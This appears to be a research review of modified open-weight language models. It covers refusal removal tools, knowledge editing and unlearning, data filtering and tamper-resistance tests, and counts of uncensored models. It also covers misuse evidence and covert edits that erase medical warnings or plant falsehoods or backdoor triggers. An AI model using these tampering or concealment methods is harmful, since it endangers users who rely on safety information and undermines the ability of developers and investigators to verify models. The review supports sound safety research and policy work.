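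Each model played the research director of an investment fund and had to bet on whether a stock would go up or down. Fafuła used 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange over 18 weeks and asked for five answers each time, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 across all four. For a given stock and week, every model read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate transcript. The original models never refused the task.

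He deliberately chose a task close to a coin flip. No model could do it well, so a consistent difference between two versions probably came from something like temperament rather than skill. The table shows how the altered models differed from their originals. The last two rows concern a sentence in which each model had to argue against its own decision.

| Change after refusal removal | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
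|---|---|---|
| Share of bets that the stock would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The increase in optimism is the best supported of these results. Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and from 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. He also predicted fewer decisions with very low confidence, but there were hardly any to begin with. He had planned to test for words of doubt but finalized the word list only after the run, so that result is more tentative.

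Both versions of each model were given the same news, and the altered versions were more optimistic than the originals even in weeks when the Polish market fell. The market's overall rise, with its main index up 15.4% over the period, is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The altered models also didn't seem to have become generally worse at the task. Both versions of Qwen followed the instructions equally well, and the altered Gemma was only slightly less specific than the original about what would change its assessment.

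Another possibility is that the altered models were less inhibited and said what the originals had held back. Fafuła replies that both models should then have become more confident, but Gemma became less confident. This argument is weaker than the others because Gemma's average confidence changed by less than 0.01. The share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower did rise from 16% to 30%, but he chose that threshold after seeing the data.

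The experiment covers one task, in Polish, with edits by one publisher. It also lacks a comparison with models altered by a similar amount for another purpose, so the optimism might come from removing refusals in particular or from changing the weights at all. Either way, a bank that uses an uncensored model to write practice scam messages shouldn't assume that the model will judge loan applications as the original did.

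Fafuła also found that the altered Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting requests, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model. He noticed only because he compared the formatted text token by token, and he discarded the whole run and repeated it. Most people who download a variant won't check this, and may blame the changes to the weights for a fault in the formatting file.

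A single knowledge edit is arguably more precise. Youssef and colleagues cite a test on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, in which edits produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. But in 2024 Li and colleagues found that most methods preserved a model's general abilities through a few dozen edits at most, although some did so through hundreds. When they made 10,000 successive edits with several methods, the models answered every question with an empty reply or random characters.

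That has changed, but successive edits still cause damage. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this damage to a fairly small set of directions in each weight matrix on which the model's general abilities depend. Each edit disturbs these directions slightly, and the disturbances add up. When the researchers protected those directions, models kept much more of their ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports a much earlier decline with another method, whose overall score on one version of Llama 3.1 fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

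Liu and colleagues found in November 2026 that a model can withstand more edits when they are calculated together than when they are applied one after another. When they edited a Llama 3 model sequentially, two well-known methods had failed by about 2,000 edits. When they calculated all the edits together, the model still worked after 10,000. They attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift. The limit on that drift grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit is calculated without regard to earlier ones, and much more slowly if each is designed to preserve them. They also derived a way to add facts one at a time that gives the same result as calculating them all together, which keeps the limit fixed, though rounding errors can still build up.

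Training can also avoid collapse. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes teaching models new facts through stories, in five successive batches. The models forgot a little of the earlier batches, but they didn't suddenly collapse or score lower on a standard test of general knowledge. A ministry that corrects thirty figures a year probably doesn't need to worry about collapse. A news agency that wants to keep its model current on thousands of changing facts has to choose its method carefully, and might do better to give the model current articles to read.

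Skills are harder to remove than facts. Proud and Fram wanted to remove Perl while losing little of the model's ability in Python and Bash, two other programming languages. When they edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell gradually at first, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, which left almost no room to stop at a chosen point. In a later test, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before removing enough Perl. Adding Bash to the material the model was supposed to keep didn't help, and all five runs in the next test failed in the same way.

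Editing a single layer was much more controlled: all five runs reached the target without too much damage to the other languages. But eight training examples were enough to restore at least half of the lost Perl, so the most controlled edits were also very easy to undo. Proud and Fram tried four ways of locating the weights or internal features behind a piece of knowledge before editing, and none clearly did better than editing without that step.

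They also found that a model can still pick out a correct answer that it doesn't give when asked directly. One model, trained to refuse geography questions, refused all 159 in the test. They then had a much weaker model suggest possible answers, and asked the refusing model whether each was right. When the correct answer was among the suggestions, the refusing model picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. An attacker wouldn't necessarily have gained much from this, because the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was right about as often overall. But the result does mean that a direct question is a poor test of whether knowledge has been removed from a model.

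Even the precision at which a modifier saves a model can mislead a tester. Developers often train with very precise numbers and publish rounded ones. Proud and Fram calculate that rounding to a common format erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In some of their runs, the published copy had therefore forgotten much less than the copy in training, so testers should check the file that people will download. The rounding also erased some very gentle attempts to bring the knowledge back, but somewhat stronger ones survived, so a developer can't rely on it as a defence.

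### Leaving knowledge out from the start

If a model relearns removed knowledge so quickly, a developer might do better never to teach it that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge about biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models were trained on the full dataset, and others on a version without the documents that seemed to concern dangerous biology.

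O'Brien and colleagues filtered the documents in two stages. A program first flagged those with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, which took very little computing and cleared more than 90% of the collection. A small AI model then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main collection. This removed some harmless biology, but they saw no loss in the models' general abilities.

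The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder of O'Brien and colleagues' two tests of dangerous knowledge. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards the researchers used for comparison.

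The retraining took 17 hours on two chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get. The documents and test questions they worked from cost more than $200,000 to make, and contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for the really dangerous material. Nobody has measured how much a determined group would have to spend.

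The protection fails if somebody gives the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and tested the models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Filtering had removed particular facts but left the ability to read, along with most of the general biology needed to understand a passage. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, but the user could often have found them too, so the model may add less danger than the test suggests.

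Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity. It did stop the models from using the passages. The two safeguards worked well together, but O'Brien and colleagues defeated every defence they tested when they combined retraining with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested teaching models false information about dangerous subjects. They had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. They suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess the answers.

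The main result has become less secure since Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the same models in October (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The same model can be written down in different ways that give identical replies but learn at different speeds. When Rosati and colleagues took this into account, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse. They conclude that filtering may do little to slow an attacker. Their retraining runs were far shorter than the longest ones in the original experiment, so they haven't shown that the filtered models would have caught up there as well. But a developer can no longer assume that a model will be slow to learn something just because its training data left it out.

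In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a way to strengthen filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical documents from the training data, then ran one training step in reverse on some of those documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They measured resistance by how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

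At about a billion weights, the model that was only filtered needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding unlearning after training raised this to 0.15 million, and suppression during training raised it to 2.09 million, about twenty times as much as filtering alone. This advantage was only about threefold in the smallest model and increased with size, which is encouraging for using the method on large models. Biology, the closest subject meant to be kept, suffered some damage, but much less than medicine.

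Still, 2.09 million tokens is not much text. It is roughly the length of twenty novels, and medical text is easy to find. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models, subjects and definitions of success all differ. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test their method against the kind of rewriting that Rosati and colleagues used. Developers can also apply the method only while training a model, so it doesn't protect open models that people have already downloaded.

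### Why refusals are harder to protect

Filtering has worked better for bodies of knowledge than for dispositions, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents. A model that has never read about a laboratory technique can't easily work out the details, but it can learn to be rude from ordinary conversation, fiction and argument. Willingness to help with anything is similar, because the model already knows how to answer questions and safety training teaches it not to answer some of them.

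Other researchers have found that models with no toxic text in their training data were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on plenty of it. One hypothesis that fits the results fairly well is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for dispositions but doubt that it applies to technical knowledge.

The division is only approximate. Casper and colleagues note that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but has failed for some narrow topics. They also note that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect. It is also unclear what a developer should filter out to prevent hacking, since the same material teaches people to defend computers.

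A developer who wants refusals to last therefore has to train the model to resist tampering. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and many reported that their models could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other people attacked them.

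In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist tampering. They used nine kinds of tampering, some hostile and some as innocent as retraining on harmless data. For each model and method, they tried 40 variations and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. They scored the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly it complied.

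At least one kind of tampering worked on every model, and the worst score for each was above 0.74. This is more worrying because the limit on lost ability meant the models were still competent. A defence can hold against one version of an attack and fail against the next, so some of the defences might have looked good in a narrower test, even though an attacker can keep trying until something works.

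Proud and Fram saw the same thing on a small scale. They trained three models to withstand one method of removing refusals, and the models still refused at least 88.8% of the time against that method. But ordinary retraining largely removed the refusals, even at the smallest amount they tested.

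## How many altered models exist and what they are used for

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers say they have removed the refusals. Anyone can count the models labeled this way, and researchers can test whether they answer harmful requests. Finding out whether anyone has used one to do harm is much harder, because a model running on a home computer leaves no record that outsiders can see.

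### Counting the variants

Sokhansanj (2025) made the most detailed count in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. His program searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unlock" and "roleplay". He kept only models that write text. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. They made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time.

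About half of the variants were based on Meta's Llama models. The share based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% after. The most common size was about eight billion weights, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Kimi K2.5 has more than a hundred times as many, so the typical uncensored model in this collection was far less capable than the ones that now worry security researchers.

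Together, the repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty supplied 85.8%. The largest account, mradermacher, held 1,593 of the repositories and seems to belong to one person. Sokhansanj sees this concentration as an opportunity, because anyone who wants to influence what gets published has only a few people to talk to.

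Counts from 2026 used narrower searches. NCITE, an American centre for counterterrorism research, found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, according to Puresource News. ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Models Pose Significant Safety Risks Without Guardrails* gives 600 for 2024. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) reports 8,159 in September.

| Date | Counted by | What they counted | Number |
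|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | Text models matching any of 18 terms | 8,608 |
| 2026 | NCITE, reported by Puresource News | "Abliterated" models | More than 6,000 |
| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | More than 6,500 |
| September 2026 | Guézennec | Models carrying the word "abliterated" | 8,159 |

"Heretic" in the July count refers to a free program that automatically removes a model's refusals. According to Puresource News, using it takes two lines of code and a few minutes. This ease of use probably explains some of the growth since 2024.

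### Why the counts differ

The July 2026 figure is lower than the September 2025 figure, but this doesn't mean that people took models down, because Sokhansanj searched for many more terms. Some of those terms also match models that nobody has uncensored. For example, a model labelled "roleplay" may be trained to play characters in a story and still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The searches also miss any altered model with an ordinary name.

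Another reason is repackaging. After one person publishes an altered model, others often convert it to a format that suits home computers, or compress it to save memory. A keyword search counts the altered model and every repackaged copy separately. For example, Sokhansanj tested a repository from the account tensorblock whose name indicates that it was a repackaged version of a Llama 3.3 model altered by another account, huihui-ai. At least 53.5% of Sokhansanj's repositories contained files in GGUF, a format designed for home computers, and he describes mradermacher and similar accounts as having made conversion routine. The number of distinct altered models is therefore probably well below 8,608.

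Leaving out compressed copies would reduce the number of models much more than the number of downloads. They made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads, because most people downloaded the model at full or nearly full precision.

One base model can have many variants, even if copies aren't counted. Abliterlitics, a project that compares uncensored models, chose 23 versions of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, for their popularity and recency, and warned that there might be more. Few variants attract much attention. In mid-2026, one Hugging Face page listed 2.77 million downloads for an uncensored version of Qwen3.6 and about 5,000 each for two others.

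Downloads are a poor measure of users. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day may download it every time. Hugging Face also hides the figures for some repositories, and its counter leaves out downloads from other sites. Ollama, where people download models to run at home, also has a collection of abliterated models and counts those downloads separately.

A more recent problem is that one download can serve thousands of people, because companies can run an altered model for customers who don't need to download it themselves. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to models on other companies' machines. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* now offers altered versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each from several companies.

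These counts cover only models whose makers advertise the change. Someone who planted false facts in a news summariser, as Youssef and colleagues fear, would be unlikely to label it, so nobody knows how many such models exist.

### What altered models do in tests

Labels can be wrong, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models alongside five unaltered ones. He favoured large and recent models and took them from different families, so they weren't a random sample. He gave each model 50 requests that DeepSeek R1 had drafted and he had revised. The requests included a phishing script aimed at elderly people and a list of loan criteria that would disadvantage North African immigrants. GPT-5 judged whether each model had complied, in full or in part. On a sample of 300 answers, its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

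The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The gap was especially wide for harmful instructions such as the phishing script, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Larger models weren't consistently more or less compliant. The most compliant model was a merger of several models, including an uncensored one that refused more often by itself.

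The labels were therefore mostly accurate, but the 80.0% doesn't measure danger. Some of the requests would be unacceptable only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Sokhansanj also scored only whether a model answered, not whether the answer would work. The test didn't include the originals of most of the altered models, so the gap between the averages doesn't show exactly what the alterations did.

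*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports a similar exercise on terrorism in *CTC Sentinel*, a journal published at the American military academy West Point. Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs, put requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up or attempt to trick the model. Two of the models were uncensored versions that third parties had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

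Many of the unaltered models also did badly. Across the whole test, models refused outright only 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content anyway. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers claimed to be researchers instead of saying they wanted to cause harm.

GLM-5.3 was even easier to get round. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple tricks overcame its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request when the researchers removed its restrictions.

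In a separate test of skill, GLM-5.3 had to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, for known flaws in web browsers. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview's release to trusted defenders because it thought the model was dangerous. A success rate of one in eight is enough for an attacker who can leave the model running until an exploit works. But that skill comes from Z.AI's training, not from removing the refusals.

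The makers of some variants publish their own test results. Stokel-Walker found that one maker calls its version of GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity" and says it has produced working ransomware. Another says its version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. These claims are advertisements, but they show what the makers think their users want. In October, Hugging Face removed one model explicitly meant for cyberattacks but left others up.

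### Why people want them

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, picked the most discussed threads on the topics that interested them, and read a sample of about 130.

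Most of the reasons people gave were unrelated to harmful requests. One member used a model in therapy and couldn't send patients' data to an outside company. Another complained that unannounced changes to a closed model had broken their work. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest provider. Others liked being able to experiment without paying for each use.

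Some did want models that refuse less. They found the safety filters on closed models paternalistic, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They described uses for uncensored models such as horror stories and erotic role-play, and some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

Lee and colleagues also show how a single alteration spreads. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train a larger version. Without anyone organising it, other members lent their computers, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in compressed formats. A search of Hugging Face would find several models that all came from one idea.

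Members of the forum worried little about misuse. They argued that bad actors will exist with or without open models, and that removing models from trusted sites would push people towards less secure sites. This is useful evidence of what enthusiasts think, but people planning crimes have good reason not to discuss them in a popular forum. The discussions also predate Heretic and the strongest of today's open models, and a sample of busy threads can't show what share of users wants a model for fiction, privacy or anything else.

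Professionals have other uses for models that don't refuse. Police may use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Guézennec, who trains people to use AI, asks Anthropic's Claude and an uncensored model called Dolphin the same question to show the class what safety training does. Abliteration.ai sells its altered GLM-5.3 partly for testing AI agents. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, one of the company's founders said defenders need to "move as fast as possible", while a critic likened abliterated models to "sociopaths".

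Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, compares AI to a search engine and told NPR that criminals use AI because it is a tool. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

All of these uses are plausible, and some clearly happen. But nobody has measured how common they are.

### Evidence of harm

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. Hadley writes that by July 2026 it contained more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. He doesn't separate altered models from ordinary chatbots, so the list is good evidence that attackers use AI but can't show that removing refusals made any difference. A link to a death also doesn't mean that the attack would have failed without AI.

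One case does involve an uncensored model. Alice, a company that researches the misuse of AI, cites NPR's account of a user in an extremist forum who used one to research explosives for an attack on a well-known tower. Alice describes only the research, not an attack.

The evidence on hacking is also indirect. As of 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco's source for this is Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thought it weakened the case for banning open models. Later that month, in "Black October", researchers disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026) then reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describing Black October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise.

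But defenders look for flaws too, and Lambert thinks much of the activity is an effort to patch the internet. A large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed, but he points out that the industry had a long history of thefts before AI. This doesn't show that an altered model caused the theft.

The clearest evidence concerns images. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 models designed to recreate particular people's likenesses. The models had come from the site Civitai, which had banned them, and people had used them to make sexual images without consent. A year later, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers were still finding models on Hugging Face that would produce sexual deepfakes. The connection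 to harm is direct because the model itself produces the abusive image, whereas someone who gets instructions from a language model still has to carry them out.

Altered language models may do more harm than the thin record shows. Someone who runs one at home has no account that a company could report to the police, and investigators might find the model only if they seized the computer. Hadley notes that prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier, and the most capable open models are recent. But refusal removal has been common since at least 2024, and if it had transformed crime, there would probably be more signs of it by now.

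### What an altered model adds

Even in a confirmed case, the offender might have been able to do the same thing without the altered model, using a search engine, an ordinary open model, a false story told to a closed model, or their own skill.

Hadley tried to measure the models' advantage over a search engine. For each request, his team used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and compared that with the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information online. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

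An offender may not need an altered model. Only two of the 27 models were altered, so at least 13 of the 15 that beat the search still had their safety training. An offender who lies about being a researcher already gets a good deal of help from ordinary models, and one who uses GLM-5.3 can apparently persuade it to help most of the time. Removing the refusals saves offenders this effort and makes the help more dependable. That matters more for someone who would give up after a refusal or two than for a determined person who knows the usual tricks.

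An altered model can also do the part of a job that a more capable model refuses to do. Sokhansanj cites researchers who had an uncensored model write basic malware, then had a more capable model with its safeguards intact improve it into ransomware. A weak altered model may therefore help a user do more harm than it could on its own.

Sceptics think terrorists have little need for any of this. In an earlier article in *CTC Sentinel*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts nearly all of this but replies that an uncensored model on a private computer is all three. He worries most about people who radicalise themselves alone. Over a long conversation, a model might settle someone's doubts or encourage them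 to go on, even if it never reveals a secret. His test doesn't measure this because each conversation had only one question.

His reply works better for small models than for large ones. A model with eight billion weights is cheap and simple to run, but it contains much less knowledge. Hadley calls the hardware needed to run the largest models a logistical barrier. In July, Hadley warned of a stripped model, close to the best available, being offered as a service to anyone with an account. Within a few months, Abliteration.ai and the companies that AllModels lists were selling access to altered versions of GLM-5.3.

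Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled and well-funded hacking team can already break into any organisation. Attackers have had AI that writes convincing scam messages for several years, and it hasn't revolutionised their operations. But he thinks altered open models can be more useful to attackers than closed ones, which companies monitor. People can remove the open models' refusals and also train them further for attacks. He wants defenders to have the best closed models, and American companies to release more open ones.

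In another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe explains that AI help with one task changes little for most criminal groups, because they don't depend on any single task it could do, but that help with all of those tasks might change a lot. A criminal could supervise a team of AI agents as they break into a network, stay hidden and spread to other machines, with no AI company able to watch or interrupt them. Part of that advantage comes from running an open model privately, whether or not anyone has altered it. A criminal who rents an altered model from a hosted service gives up some of that privacy, although Abliteration.ai promises its customers "zero retention by default" in *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*.

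## Erasing or falsifying knowledge that protects people

People who remove a model's refusals usually say so, because this attracts users. A modifier can also make a model stop telling users something they need to know, a change nobody would advertise. The model otherwise stays polite and capable, and it refuses the same requests as before.

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a health assistant on an open model. A customer who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, asks what to take for a sore back. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, and the base model outputs a warning about this. But the chain sells a lot of ibuprofen, and someone there has edited the model to remove the warning.

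A modifier can erase the knowledge, so that the assistant suggests ibuprofen without mentioning the interaction, or falsify it, so that the assistant says the two drugs are safe together. The false statement is easier to catch because someone can quote it and look it up, while an omission can pass for a short answer.

Erasing or falsifying knowledge that protects people endangers the model's user, whereas removing refusals gives users what they ask for and mostly endangers others. A filter for harmful requests wouldn't help, because a question about back pain is harmless.

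### What the customer, the company and an investigator would see

The customer sees a friendly answer with a normal dose and perhaps advice to take the tablets with food. If they ask whether the combination is safe, a falsified model may explain why it is. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a research review, notes that language models often support false health claims with scientific-sounding explanations, which makes the claims more plausible and easier to remember.

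The person at the company who made the change knows what is missing. Their colleagues see satisfied customers and test scores close to the original model's. To catch the change, a pharmacist reading the conversations would have to notice that a sentence had been left out.

An investigator who arrives months later with a complaint and a screenshot could ask the assistant the same question and confirm that the warning is missing, but they wouldn't learn why. The base model may sometimes have left it out too. A hidden instruction could be suppressing it, or the company might have removed it by accident while training the model to give shorter answers. If the investigator can get both the altered weights and the base model, they can run the comparison that Hacker and Holweg propose. A consistent difference would show that the change came after release, though it wouldn't prove that anyone intended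 it.

The investigator might also be able to recover what the company erased. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way to use copies of a model from before and after unlearning to reconstruct the text that the developer tried to remove. It treats this as a threat to privacy and recommends restricting access to such copies, but the "before" copy of an open model is already public.

### Experiments with false knowledge

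*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which changing about 1% of a model's weights was enough to falsify its medical knowledge. The experiment used open models with six to eight billion weights and 1,025 biomedical facts, each paired with a false alternative, such as insulin treating low blood sugar instead of high. An AI model wrote the test questions. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 fully consistent with the false claim.

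After the edits, the models were much more likely to complete a sentence with the false claim, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. The error also spread to other answers. In several contexts, one model described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. The edits didn't change how well the models predicted ordinary text.

The effect was weaker on questions from the American medical licensing exam. When Han and colleagues planted a false statement related to each question, Llama 3 changed its answer 36% of the time, which would still be alarming in a medical product.

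*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared everyday falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, with specialist ones full of rare terms, in five open models of seven or eight billion weights. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the false answer after an edit to a single layer.

| How they asked | Everyday falsehood | Specialist falsehood |
|---|---|---|
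| Directly | 90% | 52% |
| In other words | 70% | 47% |
| Indirectly, for example using another name for the subject | 72% | 29% |

For everyday falsehoods, Llama 3 was the easiest of the five models to change with this method. Alpaca was the hardest, and it gave the false answer to 45% of direct questions. The researchers got higher scores on some models by putting the falsehood into the conversation, but that doesn't alter the weights.

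The last row matters for the pharmacy because a single edit about "ibuprofen" might leave the warning in place for a customer who types "Advil", a brand name for the same drug. Drug interactions are probably closer to the specialist falsehoods than to the microchip example, so one quick edit would not reliably remove the warning.

The researchers also planted single stereotyped statements in Llama 3, such as that the student who is bad at maths is female. They then asked it questions whose only proper answer was that it didn't have enough information. Before the edits, it gave biased answers to 63.8% of the questions about gender and 29.6% of those about race. After an edit about gender, these figures averaged 86.4% and 51.1%. Bias about religion and sexual orientation also rose, while bias about disability fell slightly.

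The experiment closest to the pharmacy example uses the same two drugs. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) retrained models on 1,000 summaries of real hospital notes, paired with answers that recommended ibuprofen and warfarin whatever the patient's condition. They then tested the models on about 200 other patients. The table shows how often each model recommended the combination.

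| Model | Original | Retrained on ordinary answers | Retrained on harmful answers | Original with a harmful hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 3.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 1.5% | 1.5% | 91.0% | 96.5% |

The last column shows that the pharmacy chain wouldn't need to alter the weights, because a hidden instruction worked about as well. But an employee might find the instruction and leak it, whereas altered weights contain no written instruction to find.

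Yang and colleagues found that retraining on harmful answers barely affected GPT-4o's scores on two of three standard medical tests. On the third, the harmful version scored 61.2%. A version retrained on ordinary answers about medication scored 67.7%, but versions retrained on ordinary answers for other tasks scored 61.6% and 64.3%, so the harmful version's score wouldn't have stood out.

Comparing a suspect model with other models wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers asked unaltered models whether particular patients should have the COVID-19 vaccine, one recommended it for 8% of patients and another for all of them. With so much variation, an investigator can't call an answer abnormal without knowing how the suspect model's base version answered.

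These experiments made models say something false or harmful. None tested whether a modifier could make a model leave out one warning while otherwise giving good advice. That might be harder to do, and it would be harder to notice.

### Misusing unlearning

Unlearning would be the obvious way to erase a warning from a model, and two papers on improving the technique briefly mention that it could be misused. *Replay What Matters* (2026) says people could use it to suppress information or avoid accountability, and *CATA* (2026) says someone could use it to remove evidence of biased training data. Neither paper describes a case of this happening.

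The experiments have mostly examined how an outsider could exploit a developer's unlearning. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, and a developer can use unlearning to comply without training a new model. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who poses as an ordinary user and asks a developer to delete carefully chosen training examples. After the deletion, the model gives wrong answers to the questions the attacker targeted.

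They tried this on three models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each test, they chose 20 items that the model had classified correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer became wrong and another AI model judged that the reasoning supported the wrong answer. They report that the attack works reliably, even when the attacker doesn't know the training data and has to choose examples using a substitute model.

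Much of the testing concerned simple judgements, such as whether text is positive or negative, so it isn't evidence that the attack would work on drug warnings. But someone could try a similar attack on the pharmacy chain by asking it to delete a set of patients' stories that were also the assistant's best examples of bleeding. If the company complied, it would damage its own model, thinking it was protecting privacy.

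Checking deletion requests may not be enough. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that a hidden attack can get past an inspection of the text a user wants deleted. It proposes that users supply only a name and the provider work out what to remove. Attackers could then no longer choose the examples, but the provider would have more freedom to decide how much to delete.

Someone who publishes an altered open model can also falsely claim that it has forgotten certain material. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes such a model, which passes the usual checks, but a secret trigger brings the material back.

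### How well such edits suit a bad actor

Youssef and colleagues argue that knowledge edits suit people with bad intentions because the edits take little compute, are easy to make and are hard to detect, and because download sites don't verify what uploaders say about their models.

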